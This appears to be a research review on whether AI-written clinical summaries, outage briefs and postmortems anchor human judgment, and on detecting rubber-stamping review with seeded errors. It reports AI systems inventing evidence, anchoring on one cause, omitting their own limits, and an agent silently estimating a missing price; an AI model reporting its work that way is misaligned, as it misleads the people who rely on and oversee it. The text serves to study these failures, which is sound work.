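The largest trial in ordinary practice did not find an effect on doctors' decisions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, either alone or with a helper. The chatbot wrote a referral report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment.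 The report therefore combined an evidence summary with named conclusions. For the remaining patients, specialists saw only age and sex.

Specialists read each AI report for about 15 seconds. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Specialists might have saved time because they needed to ask fewer history questions, or because they explored fewer alternatives.

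Tao and colleagues checked for automation bias in 876 of the specialists' clinical notes. They trained a text classifier to tell notes written after an AI report from notes written without one, and it did about as well as guessing. The two groups of notes also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. The researchers call the classifier's failure compelling evidence that specialists were not directly adopting the AI's content.

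The analysis could have detected a broad change in how specialists wrote or how much they ordered. If AI reports had led them to list twice as many diseases or adopt the chatbot's phrasing, the two sets of notes would have differed. The researchers made copied phrasing less likely by showing the report on the patient's phone, so nobody could paste it into the record.

It could easily have missed a change in which disease a specialist named. If the reports led specialists to change some diagnoses from asthma to heart failure and about as many from heart failure to asthma, every note would still contain one diagnosis, and the full set of notes, drawn from 24 specialties, would still describe much the same mix of diseases. Detecting the influence would require comparing each patient's diagnosis with the AI's suggestion for that patient.

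Tao and colleagues did make that comparison for patients who had used the chatbot. The specialist's diagnosis substantially agreed with the report in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the notes contained no diagnosis. When the notes did contain one, agreement was therefore at least 92%. This could be because specialists adopted the report's diagnosis, because the cases were easy, or because the definition of agreement was generous, since it also counted the inclusion of accepted alternatives.

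Choosing between those readings requires a baseline, but the control patients had no AI report to compare with. The Madrid simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues had a baseline because the assistant also ran unseen in the unassisted consultations. The specialists' feedback on the tool also gives some reason to doubt that the suggestions had no influence. Of the 72 who found it useful for their decisions, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

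In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 98 patients of a Boston clinic typed their history into AMIE, a system from Google, up to five days before an urgent care visit. The clinic's doctors, residents and nurse practitioners then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. In interviews, they said the visit had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, which is close to what Xu, Zhang and colleagues had suspected ready-made AI narratives would do. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the material, the clinician thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Physicians who supervised the AI conversations warned of anchoring.

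The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether verifying took the place of searching for alternatives. Its figure for AMIE's accuracy may also be too high. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but for 52 of the 98 patients no test had confirmed that diagnosis. In many of these cases, the final diagnosis was the judgment of a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. If the list influenced the clinician, their diagnosis would be more likely to match it. But AMIE also did well on the 46 patients with test results, so such influence can explain only part of its success.

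### How to measure narrowing

An AI can also lead people to consider more explanations. Some evidence for this comes from older software that listed diseases to consider, without a narrative. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 family doctors diagnosed nine cases. Those who saw a list before they gathered further information were right about 6 percentage points more often than those without one. Seeing a list after making a diagnosis had no significant effect. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, users of a program called ISABEL added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes. They deleted no clinically important diagnoses, but they deleted important tests in 44 episodes.

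Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, investigated how such lists work. In one experiment, 248 family doctors each diagnosed two cases. For each case, they read a short description, wrote an initial diagnosis and could then request up to seven more pieces of information. In the second case, they also saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses after writing their own. On average, they requested 4.37 pieces of information with the list and 4.16 without it, and named 1.25 alternative diagnoses with the list and 1.32 without it. Neither difference was significant.

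But doctors who had seen the list rated the extra items, which were deliberately uninformative, as more supportive of their initial diagnosis, at 5.82 out of 10 compared with 5.46 without it. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that doctors who found their own idea on the list were reassured. Practice or fatigue could also have contributed, because the list always came with the second case.

Confidence was more clearly associated with how widely doctors searched. Doctors who felt surer of their initial diagnosis requested less information, named fewer alternatives and changed their minds less often. In the Everett trial, 96–97% of physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. If that confidence also made them seek less information, the trial could not have measured it, because the written cases were complete and there was no more information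 to request.

Kourtidis's experiments and the other studies suggest five usable measures.

| Measure | Breathless patient | Outage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of hypotheses | Are all her candidates heart diseases? | Are all the candidates faults in the new release? | A short list may reflect sensible priorities |
| Whether the true cause is listed | Pulmonary embolism | The 14:05 reporting job | A very long list will contain almost anything |
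| Overlap with the AI's list | Does she name the AI's diseases and no others? | Does the engineer name only the brief's suspects? | People and AI often agree independently |
| Records opened | The physiotherapist's note | The database's connection log | Opening a record is not the same as reading it |
| Tests that discriminate between hypotheses | A scan for a clot | A check of the old servers | A protocol may require the test anyway |

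The number of explanations someone lists is, on its own, a poor measure of how widely they have thought. A doctor who lists heart failure, a leaking valve and an irregular rhythm has three hypotheses, but all three are heart problems. *Green Shielding* (2026) compared language models' answers to patients' questions with replies from physicians, who typically named a few leading diagnoses and left others out. It attributes this partly to prioritisation, so a short list does not prove that a doctor failed to think of the rest.

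Scoring a list against a reference set of plausible diseases avoids some of this, but the reference set can be incomplete too. In *Green Shielding*, which used language models to build the reference sets, two clinicians working independently both found at least one diagnosis missing from 18% of the sets of plausible diseases and 20% of the sets of dangerous ones. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review of older diagnostic software, reports that the same program scored 22%, 30% and 89% for comprehensiveness in three studies. Such scores are useful for comparing groups within one experiment, where everyone faces the same cases and reference set, but nearly useless for comparing studies.

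Logs of which records people open measure their behaviour more directly. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 factual questions about each patient's heart failure. When they had a summary as well as the record, they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy was no worse, which is reassuring for questions the summary was designed to answer. But the tool drew only on discharge summaries, family doctors' notes and cardiology notes, and followed a template for heart failure, so it would have left out the physiotherapist's note.

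The tests doctors order are probably the best measure of whether they are considering fewer explanations. A doctor can write "clot" on a list and do nothing about it, whereas a scan takes time and money and can overturn the leading diagnosis. The VA study of triage notes is one of the few to measure narrowing this directly, by counting tests for a clot, but the account in that study was a few letters typed by a nurse, not an AI summary.

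### The missing experiment

A direct test would give doctors the same cases in five forms. One group would get only the patient's record. The other four would also get a summary, written by either a clinician or an AI, that opens with evidence for either the right explanation or a wrong one. For the breathless woman, the summary would open with either her knee replacement and thicker calf, which point to the right explanation, or her heart failure, which points to a wrong one. Both versions would contain the same true facts in a different order. All the doctors could open any document, and software would log which ones they opened. They would write down their hypotheses and order tests before naming a diagnosis.

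| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Record alone and human summary with the right lead | Summarising: the effect of having somebody select and order the evidence |
| Human summary and AI summary with the same lead | AI authorship |
| Right lead and wrong lead by the same kind of author | Error |

The comparison for summarising is the least clean of these, because a summary with the right lead also gives the reader a hint. A sixth group, given a summary in plain date order, would separate the two effects. AI authorship could also affect readers in two ways, through the text itself and through their beliefs about who wrote it. To test the effect of those beliefs, the experimenters could tell half the readers of each summary that an AI wrote it and the other half that a colleague did. To test omissions, they would need another version of each summary without the decisive fact.

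Combining two of the comparisons would be most informative. If a wrong lead reduces performance by 10 points when it appears in a colleague's summary and by 20 when it appears in an AI's, the extra 10 points are due to AI authorship. If the reduction is 10 points in both cases, hospitals already have the same problem with handover notes, although AI could still spread it by writing many more of them.

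*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of AI authorship. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each scenario for a version of AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each interviewer wrote a note with the findings, possible diagnoses and a plan. Experienced primary care doctors then reviewed each note alongside the full transcript and could edit it, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written it.

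Reviewers' edits did not improve the quality of the AI's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% in which they reduced it. Edits to the human interviewers' notes did not improve diagnoses in 80.0% to 83.3% of scenarios. The AI's notes were better to begin with and left less to correct. The AI had also conducted its own interviews, so its notes differed from the human ones in evidence as well as authorship. All the notes named diagnoses, nobody deliberately added a misleading one, and no reviewer worked from a transcript alone.

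Two other recent studies compared human and AI summaries by asking people what they thought of the text. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists judged summaries of research. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 70.9% of 275 Australians preferred an AI's summary of a consultation to a clinician's. Neither study measured what readers diagnosed after reading a summary.

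Sample size is one practical obstacle. If a wrong lead lowers the share of doctors who list the true cause from 75% to 65%, a trial would need about 330 independent readings of a case in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Testing whether an AI's wrong lead lowers that share by 10 points more than a colleague's would take about 670 readings in each of four groups. That is roughly 330 doctors with eight cases each, and more if a doctor tends to perform similarly across cases. The Pakistani trial of planted errors had 44 doctors with six cases each.

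## What happens when AI agents diagnose outages and write the postmortems?

Engineers can test diagnosis in a way that doctors cannot, by deliberately breaking a copy of a service and watching a person or program search for a cause the engineers already know. Researchers have tested AI agents this way but have paid less attention to the engineers who read the agents' briefs.

While a service is down, an agent can look for the fault so that somebody can fix it. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides this period into detection, triage (judging how serious the problem is and which team should take it), diagnosis and mitigation. Speed matters most here, and a rough diagnosis is good enough if it leads to a fix. Once the service is running again, the agent can write the postmortem. Writing it can take days, and other teams may rely on it for years.

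### From an alert to a named cause

Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe an assistant of that name, which they built with an unnamed company. It investigates problems in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, and its model is Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the invented checkout outage, it would work roughly like this:

1. The monitoring system posts an alert in the team's chat channel: too many checkout errors.
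2. ARGUS looks up background material. It searches for written procedures that match the alert, similar past incidents, and notes on the systems involved.
3. The model chooses a query, such as the state of the checkout servers or their recent logs. It has read-only access, so it cannot change anything.
4. The model reads the result and chooses another query. It continues until it proposes a cause or reaches its limit on queries.
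5. A fixed rule checks that the model has collected the minimum evidence for this type of alert. If not, the model has to go on.
6. ARGUS posts a brief in the channel. The cause comes near the top, followed by the evidence, suggested fixes and a confidence label. A list of the sources it consulted stays folded until the engineer opens it.

The brief names a conclusion, so it belongs to the highest of the three grades of account. It also depends on a search the engineer did not see. A model working from the hypothesis that the 13:58 release caused the outage could query the new servers, find real errors in their logs and satisfy the minimum-evidence rule without checking database connections.

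The confidence label would not reveal this. An earlier version of ARGUS asked the model how confident it was, but the answers varied between runs of the same case. The label now depends on the share of queries that succeeded and how many of the three kinds of background material turned up a match. If every query succeeded and at least two kinds matched, the label is "Very High". An agent that asked only about the release could get that label, because the calculation ignores which questions the agent failed to ask.

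### How root-cause agents go wrong

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) simplified the task to study the models' reasoning on its own. They gave six open models the alerts from 300 faults in two test systems. For each fault, the model had to rank three possible causes and explain how each could have led to the alerts. In one set-up, the model got all the information at once and answered in a single pass. In the other two, it could query a map of the system, either one step at a time or by following a plan.

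The models did badly. Qwen 3 32B, the most accurate overall, worked step by step and ranked the right fault first in 29% of cases on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. Guessing would have been right in 2% and 0.1% of cases, respectively.

To find out why, Riddell and colleagues read samples of the models' reasoning and identified 16 types of failure. Seven are general errors, such as inventing evidence or contradicting oneself. Four involve knowledge of root-cause analysis, such as blaming the component that reported an error for causing it. The other five involve how the models investigate, such as repeating the same plan without making progress. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 records of the models' work. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these records and found the labels reliable. The table shows the share of records with each of six types of failure.

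| Failure | Example from the checkout outage | Single pass | Step by step | With a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | Blames the release only because the errors came after it | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Unsupported causal link | Blames a service that checkout does not use | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Invented evidence | Cites an error message that is in no log | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
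| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Follows one late alert and ignores earlier ones from the database | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Anchoring | Examines only the release | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Failure to update | Sees the old servers failing but still blames the new version | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

The first three rows look worse than they are because a record counted if any one of its three hypotheses had the failure. The models often seemed to give a second and third cause just because the task required them.

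GPT-5 labeled a model's record as anchoring if the model went straight to one cause and considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or if it planned to check three services but checked only one. Doctors would probably call this premature closure. The models had to submit three causes whether or not they had investigated them, so the length of the final list would not have revealed the anchoring.

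Under its instructions, GPT-5 could mark anchoring only if the model had an opportunity to explore, and a model working in a single pass often had little or none. The table therefore doesn't show that letting a model investigate makes it anchor.

Anchoring was one of the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Records that showed anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely than the others to contain the right cause, and at best a little over half as likely. Part of the difference may reflect weak models doing badly at everything, rather than anchoring itself, since Llama 3.2, the smallest model, anchored more than most and was also the least accurate.

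A model could also name the right cause and explain it wrongly. Working step by step on the easier system, the small Qwen 3 4B ranked the right fault first in 27% of cases. But the route it gave for how its top-ranked fault spread was possible in only 1% of cases, because the model seldom looked at the map. An engineer who checked that explanation might reject a correct diagnosis. An engineer who saw only that the fix worked would trust the model's next explanation more than it deserved.

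Accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld traces, the records of calls between services. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models given traces focused on which service had called which and neglected other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. The connection that matters in the checkout outage is of this neglected kind, because the reporting job uses the same database as the checkout service but never calls the service.

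All six models were already far behind the leading ones when the study came out, so these percentages do not describe the agents companies use now. The catalogue of mistakes is likely to stay useful longer, because engineers can check any brief for them.

### What engineers thought of ARGUS

Senja and colleagues planted ten faults in a test system, and ARGUS named the right cause every time. Under stricter scoring, eight diagnoses were fully correct and two were partly correct. In one of those two, ARGUS identified the failing program but missed a configuration file that the program depended on. ARGUS also told apart three faults that set off the same alert, so it was not just matching each alert to a familiar cause.

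ARGUS used a much stronger model than those in Riddell and colleagues' study, but its task was probably easier. Most of the faults it investigated were configuration mistakes, such as a reference to a software version that doesn't exist, which tend to leave a clear error message. The faults in the other study's harder system included overloaded processors and lost network packets. ARGUS also investigated each fault only once, so its consistency is unknown.

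Senja and colleagues then showed some of the briefs to six engineers at the partner company. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but doubted the suggested fixes. They thought a brief would save 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar system and two to five minutes on a routine problem.

These interviews are evidence that engineers find the briefs useful, but not that the briefs improve their judgment. There was no comparison group, nobody had to find a fault, and the engineers were assessing a tool developed in their own company. The briefs also came from scenarios in which ARGUS had named the right cause, at least roughly, so the engineers' trust in the diagnoses was mostly deserved, and we don't know how they would have reacted to a wrong one.

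Some of the engineers' remarks bear on steering. One engineer skipped the usual check of Kubernetes and went straight to the cloud provider's console because the brief had named a missing file there. Skipping that check saves time when the brief is right, but the check might have exposed an error if the brief was wrong. Another engineer described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a program's files were missing. The agent could not discover that an automatic clean-up policy had deleted them, because it had no access to the cloud provider's records, and the brief did not mention this limitation. A third engineer worried about showing a high confidence label too early, because then "we guide the team into the wrong direction".

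None of these studies measured whether an AI brief anchors on-call engineers, and there may not yet be a controlled study that does. Google's comparison of incidents with and without its Incident Hypothesis measured how quickly service returned, not anchoring. A controlled study would need fairly few resources. Researchers could plant the reporting-job fault in a test system, give half the engineers a brief that opens with the release, and use the query logs to see how long each group takes to check the old servers. Senja and colleagues had planted faults and willing engineers, but the engineers only read about the faults.

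### Fixation, and why a second opinion helps

Incident responders use the term *fixation* for when a responder latches on to one hypothesis and keeps pursuing it although it leads nowhere. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses fixation in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a February 2026 post on his blog, Surfing Complexity. He sees the same behaviour in AI coding tools, which sometimes continue down an unproductive path until a person redirects them.

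He favours having several people look at the problem from different positions. They can follow separate lines of investigation, or one of them can ask how the others know that the problem is X and not Y. Each also knows a different part of the system. In his example, the people who run an overloaded database can see that the queries have changed, but only the team that sends them can explain why. Similarly, in the checkout outage, the on-call engineer knows about the release, and somebody on the reporting team knows about the 14:05 job.

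From this Hochstein concludes that a single AI agent will never fully escape fixation. That is a strong prediction, and he supports it mainly by pointing out that intelligent people fixate too. His practical conclusion is that an organisation will eventually need several responders, whether people, agents or both, because one agent may be enough for many incidents but the organisation has to recover from all of them. This conclusion doesn't depend on the prediction, since even an agent that fixates in only one outage out of fifty will eventually do so in a serious one.

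The scoring of ARGUS's briefs is a small example of how a different viewpoint can help. Two raters with similar backgrounds both gave full marks to several parts of the briefs, but a practising on-call engineer then lowered those marks. In one case, both raters had accepted ARGUS's proposal to look for a missing file in a registry that had never held it.

Having several responders offers less protection if they all start from the same brief. Suppose five engineers join the call and each reads that the release is the probable cause. Although they know different parts of the system, the reporting engineer may see no reason to mention a routine job. Adding more agents could also help less than expected, because copies of one model with the same data may well make the same mistake.

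Hochstein thinks an agent is extremely useful for telling a newcomer what is going on. But an incident changes quickly, so an accurate summary soon goes out of date. A responder who joins at 14:20 might read that the team suspects the release and is preparing a rollback. By 14:30 somebody may have found the failing old servers, while the newcomer is still working from the earlier theory.

### What a postmortem is for

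Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its workbook on site reliability engineering, treats the postmortem mainly as a way to learn from an incident and prevent a repeat. It should record what happened, how it affected users and how the team responded, then assign specific improvements to named people. It should not blame anyone, because people who fear public shame may hide facts that others need. The chapter recommends that everyone involved in the incident help write it, since one person or team alone can easily overlook an important factor.

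The chapter's main example began with the routine removal of one rack of servers. An automated process erased the rack's disks, but a later step failed, so the engineers ran the process again. The list of machines to erase was now empty, because the first run had already erased their disks. Because of a bug, the software treated the empty list as "no restriction" and sent every server of that type in the world to be erased. Thousands of servers went offline within minutes. Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres had enough spare capacity to take over.

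The bug would have done nothing that day if the later step had not failed or if nobody had repeated the process, though one could still call it the root cause. A limit on how many machines the software could erase at once would have contained the damage. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy and a well-known critic of single-root-cause explanations, argues that failures in complex systems normally need several such conditions at once. If he is right, an investigator who names one cause is partly choosing where to stop.

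That choice affects what gets fixed. If Google had named only the bug, it might have corrected one line of code. Instead, it spent several weeks adding checks to the whole process. Three years later, a similar incident took many of the same kind of servers out of service, and the earlier improvements greatly reduced its extent and speed.

Agents that look for one cause are poorly suited to writing postmortems. In the tests by Riddell and colleagues, each set of alerts came from exactly one planted fault, and a model scored by naming it. Looking for one fault is reasonable during a live outage, when the engineer needs something to fix. A postmortem on the checkout failure should also explain why one reporting job could take every database connection, why no alarm went off as they ran out, and why neither team knew what the other was doing. An agent could find the reporting job without explaining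 any of this.

### The case against AI-written reports

Hochstein wrote about AI again in June 2026, in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* on Surfing Complexity. He doesn't mind using a model for the tedious work of gathering material for a report, but he objects to having it write the report, for two main reasons.

People find out what they don't understand when they try to explain it. An engineer may feel sure that the release broke checkout. When she writes "the new version failed because", she has to finish the sentence, and she may notice that she can't say why the old servers failed too. If a model finishes the sentence for her, she gets a plausible explanation and never discovers what she couldn't explain. Hochstein expects few people to check that explanation carefully, since they turned to the model to save effort. He also points out that a model will not interview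 the people involved. An engineer who saw an early warning and dismissed it may have left no trace of that decision in any log.

The other reason is that nothing obvious happens when a report is wrong. Faulty code fails its tests, and a wrong diagnosis during an outage doesn't restore service. In both cases, as he puts it, "Nature is the ultimate arbiter". But a report can contain invented connections between systems, or omit a real one, and still look like every other report. He therefore considers AI-written reports more dangerous than AI coding or AI diagnosis.

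He offers no data for either claim. The first is plausible to anyone who has tried to write an explanation, but it assumes the author would otherwise have written with care. A tired engineer filling in a template two weeks later may not confront much either. Google's example of a bad postmortem, written by people, has an empty section on recovery, blames individuals by name and came out four months late.

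### When the service recovers anyway

The second claim depends on how well an outage tests a diagnosis. Suppose the on-call engineer believes the AI brief and starts to roll back the release at 14:25. The reporting job happens to finish at 14:27 and frees its database connections, and checkout is working again by 14:29. Everyone on the call has seen the rollback appear to work, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

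Even without such a neat coincidence, a rollback can relieve the problem for a while, whatever caused it, because it restarts the checkout servers, which can clear stuck connections. Similarly, the doctor who gives the breathless woman a diuretic while she is also on oxygen can't tell from her improvement alone whether the diuretic helped.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly the recovery should count as evidence that the release caused the outage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance the release is the cause. If it is, the service recovers within ten minutes of a rollback 90% of the time. Otherwise, it still recovers that quickly 30% of the time, because the real problem ends or the restart helps.

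| Ten minutes after the rollback | Odds that the release was the cause | Chance that it was |
|---|---|---|
| Service has recovered | 90 ÷ 30, or 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Service is still failing | 10 ÷ 70, or 1 to 7 | 12.5% |

With these numbers, a quarter of the diagnoses that seemed to work would be wrong. A failed rollback is more informative, since it cuts the chance that the release was to blame from one half to one eighth. Hochstein's contrast therefore holds best when a wrong diagnosis leads to a fix that fails, because responders in a live outage quickly see the failure. They are much less likely to notice a wrong diagnosis if the system happens to recover after the attempted fix, and the postmortem then repeats the diagnosis with what looks like experimental support.

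Later events can test a report's diagnosis. If the reporting job runs again the next afternoon and checkout fails on the old version, the report was wrong to blame the release. If the job runs once a quarter, that test comes three months later, and by then the checkout team may have spent weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Engineers can also test the diagnosis deliberately by deploying the release again in a test system and running the reporting job against a copy of the database to see which one breaks checkout. This requires a report that makes a specific claim and somebody who doubts it enough to try.

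In the meantime, other systems may treat the report as fact. ARGUS retrieves similar past incidents before it starts an investigation, so a report that lists the release as the cause could lead the next agent to suspect a release too. In medicine, a tentative diagnosis similarly becomes accepted as it passes from one clinician's note to the next.

A wrong report could even distort tests of AI. Tran and colleagues built a public test for root-cause models from incident reports by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. The correct answer is the cause each company published. Two people extracted it from each report and resolved any disagreements, which guards against misreading the report but not against mistakes by the engineers who wrote it. If a test like this included the checkout report, a model would score a point for blaming the release but not for finding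 the reporting job.

### What AI can add to the work

The strongest case for using AI here is to analyse postmortems that people have already written but nobody has time to read. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes how the online fashion retailer Zalando analysed thousands of old postmortems to find out why its databases and other data stores kept failing. Reading one carefully takes 15 to 20 minutes, so reading a thousand would take at least 250 hours.

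Zalando used a chain of model calls. One summarised each report, another identified the data stores that had contributed to the incident, and a third described in a few sentences what role each had played. The last steps looked for patterns across incidents and for improvements worth paying for. Analysis that had taken days now took hours. The analysis linked many failures of one storage service to configuration mistakes, and Zalando introduced automatic checks that, according to Kolesnikov, can prevent 25% of subsequent data-store incidents.

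Early versions with small models invented material in up to 40% of cases. One described a database failure that had never happened, because the database's name appeared in the title of a linked document. Larger models almost eliminated such inventions, but about 10% of attributions were still wrong with Claude Sonnet 4, usually because the model picked a technology that the report mentioned prominently but did not identify as the cause.

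People checked every result at first, and later a random 10% to 20%. If 100 of 1,000 short accounts blame the wrong technology, a check of that size would find 10 to 20 of them and miss at least 80. That may be acceptable for spotting broad trends, although the mistakes will be skewed toward the technologies people mention most, but not for deciding what caused a particular outage. The analysis also cannot recover what the original reports left out, and Kolesnikov notes that these reports often reflect a team's assumptions and omit subtler factors.

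In *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety*, Le, Pieper and McGarvey (2024) describe a feature of Datadog's monitoring software that uses models to draft postmortems from incident records and chat messages. Although they are writing about their own company's product, they share much of Hochstein's concern about this use of models. They write that an author who mistakes the draft for a finished report would miss the learning that is the purpose of writing one.

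The feature was designed to leave the document's author in charge. It labels the document as a draft, displays AI text differently from human text, links important statements to their sources, and shows the model's instructions, which authors can change. Le and colleagues do not report whether authors went on to investigate in depth or just accepted the text, so the effect of these measures on learning is unknown.

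The drafts were good at reproducing exact events from the logs. People were better at describing the wider technical system and working out how to prevent a repeat, which is the part of a postmortem that Google cares about most. The model was weaker here partly because it had no information about the infrastructure. It also gave too much weight to old chat messages. In one example, the incident was first reported as affecting all regions and later as affecting customers in only one, but the model did not always recognise that the second report replaced the first. Datadog found the drafts more useful for minor and moderate incidents than for the most serious ones.

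When Le and colleagues compared AI drafts with human reports, they could not be sure that the human version was more accurate. Hochstein's complaint that reports have no obvious test also applies to those written by people.

An older experiment at Google compared human and AI accounts more systematically. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, recruited 18 of the company's security analysts and selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, such as phishing, malware and stolen computing power. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model even by 2024 standards, summarised the notes that analysts had recorded during each finished investigation. Unlike ARGUS, it did not have to find a cause.

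Fifteen of the analysts read the investigation records and compared the AI summary of each incident with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human version in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the AI version in the rest. The AI summaries omitted important details in 73 cases (35%) and introduced factual errors in 89 (42%). Investigators write down their theories as they go, so a summary of their notes can repeat a theory as a finding even though later notes reject it.

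Analysts also edited AI drafts, and two others then compared the results with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of cases and the originals in 11%, and found the two equally good in the rest. Kramer and colleagues conclude that collaboration is more promising than leaving the model to work alone. The comparison probably overstates the AI's contribution, because analysts wrote the originals during a working day, whereas the editors knew they were in a study and had instructions to be complete, correct and concise. A fairer test of what the AI added would have compared the edited drafts with the summaries that analysts in the study wrote from scratch under the same instructions.

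## When does human review become rubber-stamping?

Datadog leaves a human author in charge of every postmortem its software drafts, and Duke's clinicians can open the source behind each claim in a chart summary. These checks catch errors only if the person would reject a bad draft or summary. A rubber-stamping reviewer would approve it, and that approval would leave much the same record as a careful one.

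### Why agreement proves nothing

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that doctors are checking AI summaries. If one summary in a hundred is wrong, a doctor who catches every error will accept 99% of them, and a doctor who never opens the chart but rejects a summary now and then will accept about as many. As the AI system improves, careful and careless reviewers become harder to tell apart by their acceptance rates. The same ambiguity affects the trial in western China, where specialists agreed with a chatbot's report in at least 92% of the notes that contained a diagnosis.

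Counting overrides, the decisions to reject or change an AI output, doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking the summaries. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers receive the same 200 summaries, 20 of them wrong. Reviewer A rejects ten of the wrong ones, while Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects ten at random, so both have the same number of overrides.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
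|---|---|---|
| Summaries rejected | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Wrong summaries rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Correct summaries rejected | 0 of 180 (0%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Wrong summaries approved | 10 | 19 |

One summary in ten is wrong, so B's ten random picks include one wrong summary on average and have about a one-in-three chance of including none. A manager who sees only the override rate would still rate the two reviewers equally.

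The override rate mixes two quantities. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that she rejects:

override rate = share wrong × catch rate + share correct × false-rejection rate

For A, the override rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%. For B, it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 5% = 5%. Many other combinations give the same total, so the two rates behind it can't be calculated from the override rate alone. The catch rate isn't enough on its own either, since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%.

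Rubber-stamping shows up as equal rejection rates for wrong and correct summaries. Reviewer B rejects 5% of each, so B's decisions are unrelated to whether a summary is correct. For a reviewer who approves everything, both rates are zero. A minimum override rate would not help, because a reviewer could meet it by behaving like B. If the AI system improved, even a careful reviewer might have to reject correct summaries to reach the minimum.

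### Measuring the two rates with seeded errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows which summaries are wrong. A hospital could ask experts to recheck all 200 against the full charts, but that would take a lot of time and find only 20 errors. Planting errors takes less time. The experts verify a smaller set of summaries, alter some of them, and mix them all into the reviewer's queue. Her catch rate is the share of altered summaries she rejects, and her false-rejection rate is the share of verified, unaltered ones she rejects. The trials with planted errors, such as the one in Pakistan, used a similar method to compare groups of doctors.

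Some regulators already require such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process real patients' samples alongside test samples whose correct results the regulator knows but does not disclose.

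A small test with deliberately planted errors can identify a reviewer who is rubber-stamping, but it can't reliably rank good reviewers. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. But if she catches none of 20, her catch rate for errors of that kind is very probably below 14%.

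A reviewer may notice when a summary changes "possible heart failure" to "known heart failure" but miss that it leaves out a physiotherapist's note. A test of evidence summaries therefore needs to include deliberate omissions, which the hospital can create by deleting a true and important fact. Planting only false statements won't show whether reviewers catch omissions, the errors they are least able to see.

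Seeded tests can also make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so a reviewer who sees a seeded error every hour may stay more alert than one who sees a real error every month. In hospitals, a doctor might also treat a patient based on a planted error. To prevent this, hospitals could use old cases or reveal each error as soon as the doctor has recorded a decision.

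### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on how people review an AI agent's account of its own work. It reports three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants saw the agent's answer to a question along with some account of its steps, so the studies tested a named conclusion and a summary of evidence together.

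In the first study, participants used the existing display, which combined a long list of actions with screenshots and short summaries. One task was to work out how much a family visiting Seattle's aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most commonly (in six attempts) because the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

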